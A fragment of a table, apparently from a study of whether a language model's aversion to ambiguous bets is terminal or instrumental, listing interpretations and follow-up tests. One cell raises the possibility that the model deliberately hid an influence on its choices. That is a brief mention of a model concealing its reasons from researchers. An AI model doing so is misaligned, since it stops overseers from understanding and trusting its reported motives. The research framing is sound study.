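| Terminal, shifts | The explanation probably left out at least one instrumental influence. | That the model has no terminal dislike, or that it deliberately hid the other influence | Remove the instrumental reasons separately to find which one matters, then measure what remains |
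| Terminal, persists | The result is consistent with the stated motive, and the residual limits how large a terminal dislike could be. | That the model dislikes ambiguity for its own sake, since complexity, disbelief or the wording could have the same effect | Compare unknown odds with numbered tickets, use the starred balls to separate words from odds, and explain the coin bet |
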